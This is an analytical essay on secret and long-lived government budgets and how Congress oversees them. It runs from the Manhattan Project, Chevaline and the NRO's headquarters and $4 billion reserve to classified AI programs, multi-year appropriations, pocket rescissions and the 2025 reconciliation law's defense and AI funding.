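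In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that William Richardson, a taxpayer, could not sue to find out how the CIA had spent its money. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury of their own, and paying taxes is not usually enough. In 1968 the court had made an exception for taxpayers who challenge a use of the taxing and spending power that breaks a specific constitutional limit, such as the ban on establishing a religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Richardson did not fit the exception because he was not challenging a tax or an appropriation, and that every other citizen had the same complaint.

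Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and he took this as a sign that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and, in the end, to voters. In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart argued that the clause creates a duty to publish, and that a person to whom the government owes information can sue for it even if many others are owed the same. The majority's position is hard to square with the facts of the case, because voters would have to judge a budget they cannot read. A member of Congress fared no better in 1977, when a federal appeals court turned away Representative Michael Harrington's challenge to the CIA's funding and reporting rules.

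The total intelligence budget stayed secret for most of the next three decades, even when it was easy to work out. In a 1996 House debate, Bernie Sanders proposed cutting intelligence by 10%. He put the cut at about $3 billion, which implied a total of about $30 billion. His ally Barney Frank then complained that the law barred members from telling the public the total.

Congress eventually required publication, on the advice of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. According to the *IC Budget* page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, a 2007 law requires the director to publish the total that Congress appropriates for the National Intelligence Program. The government has also published the requested total since 2011. The Pentagon discloses a separate total for its Military Intelligence Program, although no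 statute requires it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Outsiders can learn very little from these totals. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The figure was the same the year before. If officials doubled AI spending within it and cut something else, no outsider could tell. The military request rose by almost half in one year, from $33.6 billion to $50.0 billion, and the only explanation in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* was that it matched the secretary's strategic priorities.

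### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, predates all of these rules. The Army took charge of it in 1942. Its money came at first partly from emergency funds that President Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, and later from broad war accounts with titles such as "Expediting Production". Congress had approved this money, but for purposes so general that almost no member knew what it was paying for.

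Some members of Congress noticed the construction. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and he did.

By early 1944 the Army needed about $600 million more, too much to get past the appropriators without help. On February 18 Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush told three House leaders what the money was for. In June the Army's side briefed four senators. These seven of the 531 members of Congress came from both parties and agreed to get the money through without explaining what it was for. A few House appropriators learned more in 1945 and toured the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

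In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending on the Manhattan Project was nearing $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. The project had cost about $1.85 billion by October. Officials expected to account for the money after the war, which probably restrained them even without hearings. A peacetime program has no comparable end point at which officials would expect to account for its spending.

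### Chevaline

Conservative and Labour governments in Britain both kept the Chevaline program secret in peacetime. The program began in the early 1970s to improve the front end of Britain's Polaris submarine missiles, so that the warheads could get past the missile defenses around Moscow. Labour had a particular reason for secrecy, because its October 1974 manifesto had renounced any new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. A small group of ministers handled the decisions. The House of Commons approved the money every year as part of the defense Estimates, which did not identify it.

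On January 24, 1980, Francis Pym, the Conservative defense secretary, told the Commons about the program and its cost of about £1 billion. The 1972 estimate had been £175 million. British prices roughly tripled over those years, so inflation alone would have raised the estimate to about £540 million.

In 1982, after the Ministry of Defence had spent most of the money, the Commons' Public Accounts Committee criticized it for continuing such a large project without telling Parliament. The ministry afterwards began giving the committee an annual statement on its biggest projects, which became one of Parliament's main tools for tracking defense overruns.

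The government had good reason to hide how the new warheads worked, but a much weaker case for hiding their cost. Parliament could have discussed a rising figure for "Polaris improvements" without helping Soviet engineers much. Hiding the cost spared Labour ministers an argument with their own party.

### The National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs American spy satellites, and the government kept its existence secret until 1992. In 1994 Senate auditors examined the four-tower headquarters, about a million square feet in size, that the NRO was building in northern Virginia. President Clinton declassified the project in August, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held an open hearing two days later.

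*NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), a hearing record of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, shows how the committee had lost track of the cost. The chairman, Dennis DeConcini, said the committee had received pieces of information, most of them inconsistent or incomplete. When the NRO wanted to move $22 million to the project in November 1992, it told committee staff that the building would cost $175 per square foot but gave no total. Staff later calculated a total of $186 million. In the spring of 1994 the NRO gave the auditors a chart showing a total project cost of $347 million. By the day of the declassification the price was $310 million.

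John Warner, the senior Republican, explained that the NRO had put the money for the building in the "base" of its budget, the operating costs carried over from earlier years. Reviewers tend to look at what has changed since last year, so they ask few questions about costs in the base. Congress had recognized this danger and, in the negotiated report on the fiscal 1994 intelligence bill, demanded complete details of each program's whole request, not only the changes. But the NRO's next request put the building in the base again. The agency had also bypassed the normal procedures for military and civilian construction by using the CIA director's "special authorities", flexible spending powers that date largely from 1949.

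The NRO had a serious defense. Moreno (2015), in *Westfields—Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines*, a history from the agency's own research center, concludes that officials reported the project to Congress, which authorized it. She notes that senators had pressed the NRO to bring its scattered offices together. A joint Pentagon and CIA review in November 1994 found that the price was reasonable and that the NRO had not misled Congress, but also that oversight was weak and reporting was often unclear. Members of the House intelligence committee said that Congress had been informed, and DeConcini was careful to speak only for his own committee.

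The review and the history both came from agencies with a stake in the findings, but the senators' testimony supports part of the agencies' case. Warner denied that Congress had known nothing and noted that the committee could have cut off the money in any of those years. "It is clear we should have asked more questions," DeConcini said. Congress restricted the use of some of the building money that year.

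### Four billion dollars in reserve

A much larger sum came to light over the next two years. Congress usually funds an aircraft carrier in full at the start, but it paid for spy satellites in instalments, so a late budget could interrupt work on a satellite. Appropriators had long ago agreed to let these programs hold some money in advance. Norman Dicks, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described the practice in a debate printed in the Congressional Record of May 22, 1996.

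The National Reconnaissance Office's satellites worked better than planned, so replacements could wait, but Congress had already provided the money for them, and it piled up. Between 7 and 12 programs held unspent balances. The money did not lapse each September, so officials had no yearly deadline for explaining it, and because the programs were secret, no outside analyst could add up the balances. Larry Combest, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the office's reporting had been shoddy even to the Director of Central Intelligence, who oversaw all the spy agencies.

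Investigators first put the total at $1 billion, then at $2 billion. The director, John Deutch, had a chief financial officer appointed at the NRO, and the new officer went back through the accounts one by one. In May 1996 the figure reached about $4 billion.

Dicks and Combest insisted that nobody had wasted or stolen anything. Dicks called the money a management reserve that the programs would eventually have needed, and he blamed "lousy bookkeeping". Frank thought the agency had been clever. By underspending in one place, it had built up money it or the Pentagon could use elsewhere, and Congress had not punished anyone for it. Combest conceded that none of the money had gone to reduce the deficit. Some had paid for operations in Bosnia and other defense needs.

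Frank also mocked a new law that let programs carry forward only one month's money, because the reported total had doubled after it passed. He was wrong, since the limit applied to later budgets and the accountants were still counting old money. His point about incentives was stronger, because Congress had for several years appropriated new money to an agency that already held billions, so the annual vote was not checking what the agency needed.

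The NRO's internal oversight had not made up for this. The Department of Defense and CIA Inspectors General's *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) praised the agency's management of satellites but judged senior officials lax about administration. The NRO's former inspector general had not consistently checked whether managers acted on audit findings. The former director had doubted that he could balance oversight against the burden of extra procedures. The inspectors did not examine the $4 billion, which they left to a separate audit ordered by Congress.

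### What the cleared committees see

Supporters of classified budgets can fairly reply that oversight exposed both NRO affairs, if slowly. Senate staff found the building's cost, and a new finance chief found the reserve. Cleared committees also receive far more detail than the public realizes. In 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of a secret budget justification leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The summary volume alone ran to 178 pages and broke down a $52.6 billion request by agency and purpose.

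In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required by law that the new Atomic Energy Commission keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee built up expert staff and had real power over a highly secret program, but critics later complained that it had become a promoter of nuclear energy. A secret committee can easily grow close to the program it oversees because so few outsiders are able to contradict it.

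The House intelligence committee seems dissatisfied with the budget information it receives. It passed its fiscal 2027 authorization bill on July 20, 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), members wrote in the bill that a "significant" amount of intelligence money is missing from the budget justifications. The bill would require the full cost of every program, project and activity, which is close to what Congress demanded after the NRO put its building in the base. Members also noted that only one intelligence agency has ever received a clean financial audit, although the law has required annual audited statements since 2014. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that the bill would prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees.

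### Secret AI work since 2025

The government discloses little about its classified AI programs. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, but those ceilings don't show what the department spent or what it did with the models. The House committee's 2026 bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, but its unclassified text gives no figure. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House has also declined to publish its framework for testing companies' models.

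On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum. Trump ordered the military and the spy agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly, from several suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can switch off or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

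The accountability provisions in Trump's memorandum run up the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use within the Constitution and privacy law. Agencies must drop companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but an agency head can grant an exception of up to one year and must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require any reports to Congress, though the older statutory duty to keep the intelligence committees informed still applies. A classified annex was due within 90 days. A standard closing clause rules out any right that an outsider could enforce in court, so a citizen who objected to the program would be no better placed than Richardson.

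The text leaves Congress one check, its control over funding. The secure computing centers and the AI test range that Trump wants are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so officials will have to ask Congress for the money, though probably in a classified request.

Specialists disagree about how much the memorandum changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and thinks human commanders are the right people to hold responsible, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to follow its own rules. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the limits into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy, accuses the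 administration of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Nguyen also describes the dispute behind the contract rules. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, labeled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitors. Outsiders learned of these terms through the dispute, and would not have found them in a budget document.

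In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, describes two obstacles to overseeing classified AI programs. The inner box is the AI system itself, because even experts often cannot say why it produced a given result. The outer box is secrecy, which shuts out most of the people who might test the system or challenge its use. Deeks argues that the usual overseers, including Congress, the courts, inspectors general and agency lawyers, will struggle to judge whether such systems are lawful and competent. She looks to others who can sometimes see inside, such as allied governments and the companies that build the models.

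The NRO affair supports her concern, since Congress had trouble overseeing a building and a bank balance, which are much easier to understand than a model. A cleared member who reads that an agency spent $300 million on access to frontier models still doesn't know how often the models made mistakes or what officials did with the output. However, software can keep a full log of its inputs and outputs, which few human analysts do, so AI could make some secret work easier to check if someone with authority demands the logs.

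The Senate committee's 2026 bill would address some of this by requiring the director of national intelligence to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. It would also order a review of the AI tools that intelligence agencies use in choosing targets for lethal strikes, and require labels on those tools' output.

Deeks has suggested a stricter model, the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each secret operation personally and notify the intelligence committees. Applied to the riskiest military and intelligence uses of AI, it would make a named person answerable and notify Congress without relying on it to read a budget line correctly. But the law lets the president limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Unless Congress left out that exception, the most sensitive AI systems could have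 about as few overseers as a waived special access program.

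## Money that lasts several years

An intelligence committee that learns little from one year's classified request can expect another request the following year. Congress gives up some of that advantage when it gives an agency several years to spend its money. It does this often, sometimes for good reasons, and mostly in unclassified programs.

### How long an appropriation lasts

Agencies must commit one-year money by September 30. Multi-year money is available until a later date that Congress writes into the law. No-year money has no end date, and the usual wording is that it will "remain available until expended". The bill's text must specify any period longer than one year, as Aherne (2024) explains in *Appropriations Duration of Availability*. Under House and Senate rules, an existing law must also authorize the longer period. Such periods are still common, and Congress sometimes gives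 a single account several end dates. For example, an AI testing program might get one-year money for salaries and no-year money for its computing center.

If Congress gave the testing program two-year money for fiscal 2027, officials could sign contracts until September 30, 2028. They would then have the usual five years, until September 30, 2033, to pay the bills from those contracts.

Congress can also make an advance appropriation, which is money in this year's law that an agency cannot touch until a later year.

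### The argument from defaults

The main objection to multi-year money is that it makes a program harder to end. The House, the Senate or the president can each end an annually funded program by refusing to renew its funding, but all three normally have to agree to cancel multi-year money before it runs out. If the president supports the program, its critics need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A program backed by the president but only 40% of each chamber could therefore lose annual funding but keep multi-year funding.

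The gap between annual and multi-year money is narrower in practice, because Congress rarely votes on one program at a time and its usual stopgap funding bills carry most annual programs past a missed deadline. How long money stays available also doesn't determine how often Congress votes on it. Aherne points out that many accounts receive multi-year money every year. The Pentagon's research accounts, for example, get two-year money annually, so their managers still face the appropriators each year. Congress loses much more leverage when it provides several years' worth of funding in one law, as it did for semiconductor factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022 and for defense in the 2025 reconciliation law.

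The veto also protects a program only while the president wants to keep it. A 1974 law lets his proposal to cancel money, called a rescission, pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes to end debate. In July 2025 Congress passed the first such bill since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). Among other things, it cancelled about $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. Congress had funded the corporation two years ahead since the 1970s to shield it from political pressure, but the president and a bare majority in each chamber ended that protection within two months.

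### The rush in September

Expiry dates also have a drawback. An agency that doesn't know what it will need tends to hold money back for surprises. If none come, it has to spend the reserve by September 30 or lose it. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) tested whether this leads to bad purchases. Using records of nearly all federal contracts, the paper found that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, which put nearly 9% of annual contract spending into that week. In the 2010 draft, which covered 2004 through 2009, the spike appeared at every major agency.

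A spike doesn't prove waste, since an agency might sensibly schedule purchases for September or receive its money late. Liebman and Mahoney therefore used ratings of $130 billion of information technology projects to compare the timing of purchases with their quality. In the 2013 version of the study, year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than others to score below the middle of the rating scale. The Justice Department, which could carry unused technology money into later years, showed neither a year-end spike nor a drop in quality in its technology spending. In Liebman and Mahoney's model of agency spending, letting agencies roll money over produced a gain of up to 13%, and more limited rules achieved a large part of that gain.

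The Justice Department comparison is the study's most persuasive evidence because it shows an agency behaving differently without the spending deadline. It covers only one agency, though, and the ratings rest largely on agencies' reports on their own projects. But the purchases in the study were for software and computing, which are close to what a government AI program would buy.

The findings support letting agencies keep leftover money more than they support funding a program for five years at once. Congress could let an agency carry over a small share of its budget and still vote on the program every year. But Congress would need accurate reports of the balances, which it did not have when the National Reconnaissance Office built up its $4 billion balance.

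### Project BioShield

Another argument for multi-year funding applies when a government needs companies to invest first. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or nerve agents, because the government would be almost the only customer and a future Congress might decide not to buy. A government that wanted companies to develop specialized security hardware for AI systems might face the same problem.

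Congress responded with Project BioShield, a guaranteed market for such drugs and vaccines. The homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2004 provided $5.593 billion to buy them over ten years. Officials could commit no more than $3.4 billion of it in the first five years, according to the government's page on *Project BioShield Funding*, and the money became available only with the president's approval.

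The Department of Health and Human Services committed about $3.3 billion to countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Its largest early deal, in 2004, promised VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department cancelled the contract two years later when the company missed a deadline. The government lost little money because it had agreed to pay on delivery, but this arrangement left VaxGen to finance years of testing itself.

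Later Congresses cancelled or transferred elsewhere $2.291 billion of the fund, about 41%. Some transfers paid for the advanced development of countermeasures, the stage at which companies like VaxGen ran short of money, and others paid for pandemic influenza preparations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. When the ten years ended, Congress authorized $2.8 billion for fiscal 2014 through 2018, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. It did not set up another reserve, so the program went back to asking appropriators for money each year.

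It is hard to know how much of the stockpile Congress would have funded through annual bills, but the fund let the department sign large contracts for products that did not yet exist. Few companies would have accepted such contracts with only one year's money behind them. Still, a company that counted on the full $5.6 billion would have been badly wrong. Congress repeatedly changed the fund through ordinary spending bills, without having to override a veto, so it kept a good deal of control even over a ten-year appropriation.

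### Long contracts and large projects

Multi-year procurement also gives companies a reason to invest, but through the contract. The Pentagon signs one contract for several years of purchases, usually up to five, while Congress still provides the money year by year. If a later Congress refuses to fund the contract, the government owes a cancellation charge. Congress must approve these contracts in law, and the Pentagon must show that the design is stable, the need is steady and the savings are significant.

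The Senate Appropriations Committee supported multi-year munitions contracts in 2026, but warned in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that unless the base budget includes enough money for them, they lock up "increasing shares of total budget authority" and make it harder for the Pentagon to respond to unforeseen needs. The administration had asked for $43.4 billion in one-time money, outside the annual bill, to start these contracts. The committee called this "at best, a contradiction in terms", since a company that builds a factory needs orders after the one-time money has gone.

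The appropriators have an interest in the outcome, because money outside the annual bills reduces their power, but their reasoning still holds. A contract that commits a fifth of a budget for five years leaves the other four-fifths to absorb every cut and emergency. They also advised against these contracts for products without a mature design or proven production. Frontier AI models, which companies replace every few months, would fail that test, though the buildings and power supply for a government computing center might pass it.

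The executive branch's general policy for large assets is full funding, rather than payment in stages. Congress provides the whole cost of a ship or building at the start, in multi-year or no-year money, even though the bills will arrive over several years. Full funding gives up some annual leverage, but members see the total price before anyone signs a contract. The Senate intelligence committee did not have that figure when the National Reconnaissance Office began its headquarters. Paying in stages gives members more votes, but the later votes give them less leverage because few members want to abandon a half-finished building.

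### When the president withholds the money

A program can also lose money that Congress has already provided. President Nixon refused to spend billions of appropriated dollars, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel money sends Congress a special message, and agencies may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't pass a bill cancelling the money, the agencies must release it.

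In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days to consider the request are over. President Trump did this on August 28, 2025, with nearly $5 billion of foreign aid that was due to expire on September 30.

The president's budget office and GAO disagree about whether pocket rescissions are legal. The budget office argues that the Impoundment Control Act allows 45 days of withholding and makes no exception for the end of the year. It adds that Congress barred deferrals, which are temporary delays, from running into the next fiscal year but put no such limit on rescissions. GAO replies that the money "shall be made available" unless Congress cancels it, and that an agency cannot make expired money available. In GAO's view, a pocket rescission also resembles the line-item veto, which the Supreme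 Court struck down in 1998 because it let a president unilaterally cancel parts of a law.

GAO has the stronger argument. The budget office is right that the act doesn't mention the end of the year, but the act sets out a procedure for asking Congress, and under the office's reading Congress's answer makes no difference.

The courts have not settled the question. Nonprofit groups that receive foreign aid grants were already suing, and on September 3, 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion of expiring aid, including the $4 billion in Trump's message. Ali apparently went further than GAO and found that a message gives the president no authority to withhold money at all. On September 26, four days before the $4 billion expired, the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding it in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority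 thought the 1974 act probably prevents private groups from suing to enforce spending laws in this way, but said this was not a final decision.

Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented. She thought the act's text refuted the majority's view, and the act does say it does not affect "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation" over an impoundment. Public Citizen's *The Supreme Court's Decision in AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, a fact sheet from the plaintiffs' side, called the order an invitation to continue.

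Trump sent a second late message on September 25, 2026, covering about $810 million in 11 accounts, with five days left in the fiscal year. Four days later, GAO repeated in a letter to congressional leaders, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, that he could not let the money expire. Housing groups, education grant recipients and several states sued (Roll Call, *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback*, 2026). Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry date for nearly $56 million of housing counseling grants but had not yet ruled on the groups' wider request (Hood-Nuño, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*, 2026). By October 7 no court had accepted the administration's reading of the act on its merits, according to *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a report by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes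 the practice.

The act lets the head of GAO sue, but only after a 25-day wait. When the president leaves only five days before the money expires, it will lapse before GAO can go to court. The Congressional Research Service lists shortening the wait among Congress's options, but the Senate rejected a ban on pocket rescissions in January 2026. GAO had not sued by early October. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said GAO's acting head was "understandably" wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. Press coverage collected by fedbudgetguy, a newsletter on budget policy, reported both her remark and the fact that GAO had not sued.

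States have done better against broader freezes. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a government-wide funding freeze in a case brought by 24 attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026).

### Whether long-lived money is safer

Pocket rescissions work only on money that is about to expire. One-year money is exposed every September. Five-year money is exposed only in its last September, and only the part the agency hasn't committed, while no-year money is never exposed. The difference mattered in the foreign aid case, where the plaintiffs were suing over roughly $30 billion but the emergency fight narrowed to funds close to expiring, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Foreign Aid Block Stopped as Billions Set to Expire* reports. The plaintiffs could keep pursuing their claims to the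 rest.

Multi-year money is also easier for an administration to withhold by moving slowly, because no deadline forces officials to act and they can say for years that they are still planning. In 2021 Congress provided $5 billion over five years for electric vehicle chargers. The Trump administration suspended the program in February 2025, and GAO concluded that May that the administration was illegally withholding the money. The program had never appeared in a rescission request, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Rescission Proposal Builds on Illegal Impoundments, Would Undermine Future Funding Deals*. Congress had funded the program under President Biden, and the longer money lasts, the more likely it is that a president who dislikes its purpose will take office before it is spent.

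However, delays do more lasting damage when funding is annual. According to fedbudgetguy, the magazine *Science* reported in March 2026 that the White House budget office was slowing the release of research funds to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. If an agency gets one-year money too late to commit it, it loses the money on September 30. No-year money is still available when a lawsuit ends or a new president takes office. That would help a half-built computing center more than a team of AI evaluators, many of whom would probably have found other jobs by then.

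## Mandatory money passed through budget reconciliation

In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion through budget reconciliation, outside the annual appropriations bills. This was the largest recent block of five-year money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had never before used reconciliation to add money for the department. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for another $350 billion through reconciliation, including nearly all the money for its main drone program.

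### How reconciliation works

Congress created reconciliation in 1974 to bring tax and spending laws into line with its own budget plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) divides it into two phases. In the first, the House and Senate adopt the same budget resolution, a plan for total spending and revenue that doesn't go to the president. The resolution can instruct named committees to change the laws they oversee so that spending, revenue or the deficit rises or falls by a set amount over a set period. It cannot require a committee to choose particular policies.

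In the second phase, the committees write their parts, and the Budget Committees combine them into one bill without changing the substance. Senate debate is limited to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster the bill and supporters don't need the usual 60 votes to end debate. When the time runs out, senators may still offer amendments, but they vote on them one after another with almost no discussion.

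The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, is the main limit on what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that fails one of its six tests. A provision fails if it doesn't change spending or revenue, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to some other aim. It also fails if it falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it, adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, or changes Social Security's retirement and disability programs. Finally, it fails if it costs money when the committee has missed its budget target. A successful objection removes the offending text but leaves the rest of the bill intact, and overriding an objection takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, reviews drafts beforehand, and senators rewrite or drop the provisions she advises against.

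Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980 and enacted 24, on average 148 days after adopting the budget resolution. The 2025 law took 85 days.

The dollar targets were not firm. The April 2025 budget resolution limited the House Armed Services Committee to adding $100 billion to deficits over ten years and its Senate counterpart to adding $150 billion. The House passed a version with $147.7 billion for defense. The House Budget Committee conceded that this exceeded the House instruction but said it met the Senate's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office expected the final defense title to add about $149.5 billion to deficits, just under the Senate limit.

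### What Congress gives up

A weapons program normally needs approval from both the Armed Services Committees, which authorize it, and the Appropriations Committees, which fund it. Reconciliation instructions for defense go only to the Armed Services Committees. In 2025 those committees set the policy and provided the money in one bill, and the appropriators had no formal role.

The minority party also loses bargaining power. A regular spending bill usually needs some minority votes in the Senate, so the party can ask for reports, limits or smaller sums in exchange. Under reconciliation, a united majority has no reason to offer these concessions.

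The 2025 law also structured its funding differently from an annual defense law, which funds accounts, such as Navy research or Army procurement, and comes with tables of budget lines. The 2025 law named purposes and amounts, but no committee report or explanatory statement tied them to budget lines. Several provisions paid for the "development, production, and integration" of a weapon without specifying the split between research and purchases. Others named two services without dividing the money between them. A June 2025 draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Title II—Committee on Armed Services* (2025), which the final law largely followed, had a single $1 billion item for upkeep across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force.

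This makes reprogramming hard to detect. If the law never set a starting allocation, members of Congress will struggle to tell when the department has moved money or whether it owed them notice.

In one respect, though, the 2025 law is stricter than an annual bill. The amounts written into its text are binding, whereas an annual bill's line tables are usually only guidance. Congress provided $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems, and the Pentagon cannot spend it on barracks. How much an item constrains the Pentagon depends on its wording. Another provides $250 million to advance the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which would cover almost anything a defense AI office might want to do.

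The Byrd rule also makes it hard to attach reporting duties. Both the House bill and the Senate committee's draft would have required the Pentagon to report, line by line, how it planned to divide the money. The Senate parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of this requirement broke the rule, presumably because a report doesn't change spending, and the final law omitted it. The law does require a plan for military construction, so some reporting duties can survive, but they have to pass a test that the spending itself passes automatically.

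Members can sometimes keep a policy in a reconciliation bill by making it a condition of the money. The House version of the 2025 bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senate sponsors rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding, and the parliamentarian allowed a version of that condition. The Senate then removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. A safety requirement for a government AI project could probably pass the parliamentarian's review in the same form, such as a rule that a laboratory gets no money for a model until it has tested the model. A duty to send Congress the test results would be much more likely to fail that review if it were not tied to funding.

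For oversight of the whole $156.2 billion, Congress gave the Pentagon's inspector general $10 million, or about one dollar for every $15,600.

### The AI money in the 2025 law

The clearest AI items are in the section on low-cost weapons, which provided $16 billion. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005*, an entry in a Georgetown University catalog of AI laws, counts $1.219 billion of AI funding there. The money covers AI for attack systems, a digital test environment, better AI at the Pentagon's test-range office, AI work at Cyber Command and the "ecosystem" item.

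Autonomous weapons received much more. Defense One's *Pentagon's spending plan doubles down on land, air, sea robots* describes a plan that includes $1.5 billion for small surface drones, $2.1 billion for medium drone boats, $1.3 billion for underwater drones and their payloads, and $1.4 billion to expand the industry that makes drones. Another $450 million would apply AI and autonomy to shipbuilding. The law therefore spent about $1 billion on AI or closer to $10 billion, depending on whether drones count as AI. There was no official breakdown because the law had no accounts or line tables.

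All the defense money is available until September 30, 2029. The Energy Department's main AI item, $150 million, was available only until September 30, 2026, less than fifteen months after the president signed the law. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, the department was to use the money to provide AI models to scientists through an "American science cloud" and begin "seed efforts" toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering. Congress funded this early work on self-improving AI, one of the developments that most worries safety researchers, in one short section of a very long tax and spending law.

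The money did reach projects. In *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for AI, including the science cloud and a consortium to build the models. The department credited both the 2025 law, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut, and its other appropriations. An appropriations subcommittee can ask how the two were combined when it receives the department's next annual request, but the reconciliation process includes no such request.

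### The spending plans

The Pentagon had to write its fiscal 2026 budget before it knew what the reconciliation law would say. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, the budget office held back the details for months, and its director reportedly said this was partly to avoid confusion while Congress debated the reconciliation bill. The line-by-line request arrived on June 26, 2025, a week before the final vote.

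It assumed that Congress would provide $113.3 billion of reconciliation money for use in fiscal 2026, and it relied on a House committee draft to guess how Congress would divide it. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the budget counted on items that "simply are not in that bill". The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025), dated July, put the plan's match with the House draft at 88 percent. Set beside the law, it fits less well:

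| Purpose | Pentagon plan for fiscal 2026 alone | Provided by the law through September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding | $30.6 billion | $29.2 billion |
| Missile defense | $25.6 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Quality of life | $8.2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Border support | $5.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cybersecurity and efficiency | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Munitions and supply chains | $8.7 billion | $25.4 billion |
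| Low-cost weapons, including AI | $4.9 billion | $16.0 billion |

In five of the law's eleven spending sections, the department planned to use more money in one year than Congress had provided for the whole period. Some of the gap may come from sorting the same projects under different headings. An explanatory statement is meant to prevent such mismatches, but this law had none, so the two sides had to settle the matter by letter.

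On July 22, Wicker and Mike Rogers, his Republican counterpart in the House, reportedly wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain how their committees had meant the money to be spent and to ask for a plan by August 22. In October, two months late, the Pentagon reportedly sent a classified plan that covered only about $90 billion of the $156.2 billion. Wicker and Rogers had written the law and belonged to the president's party, but they had no annual bill of their own in which to cut the money, and their letter wasn't legally binding.

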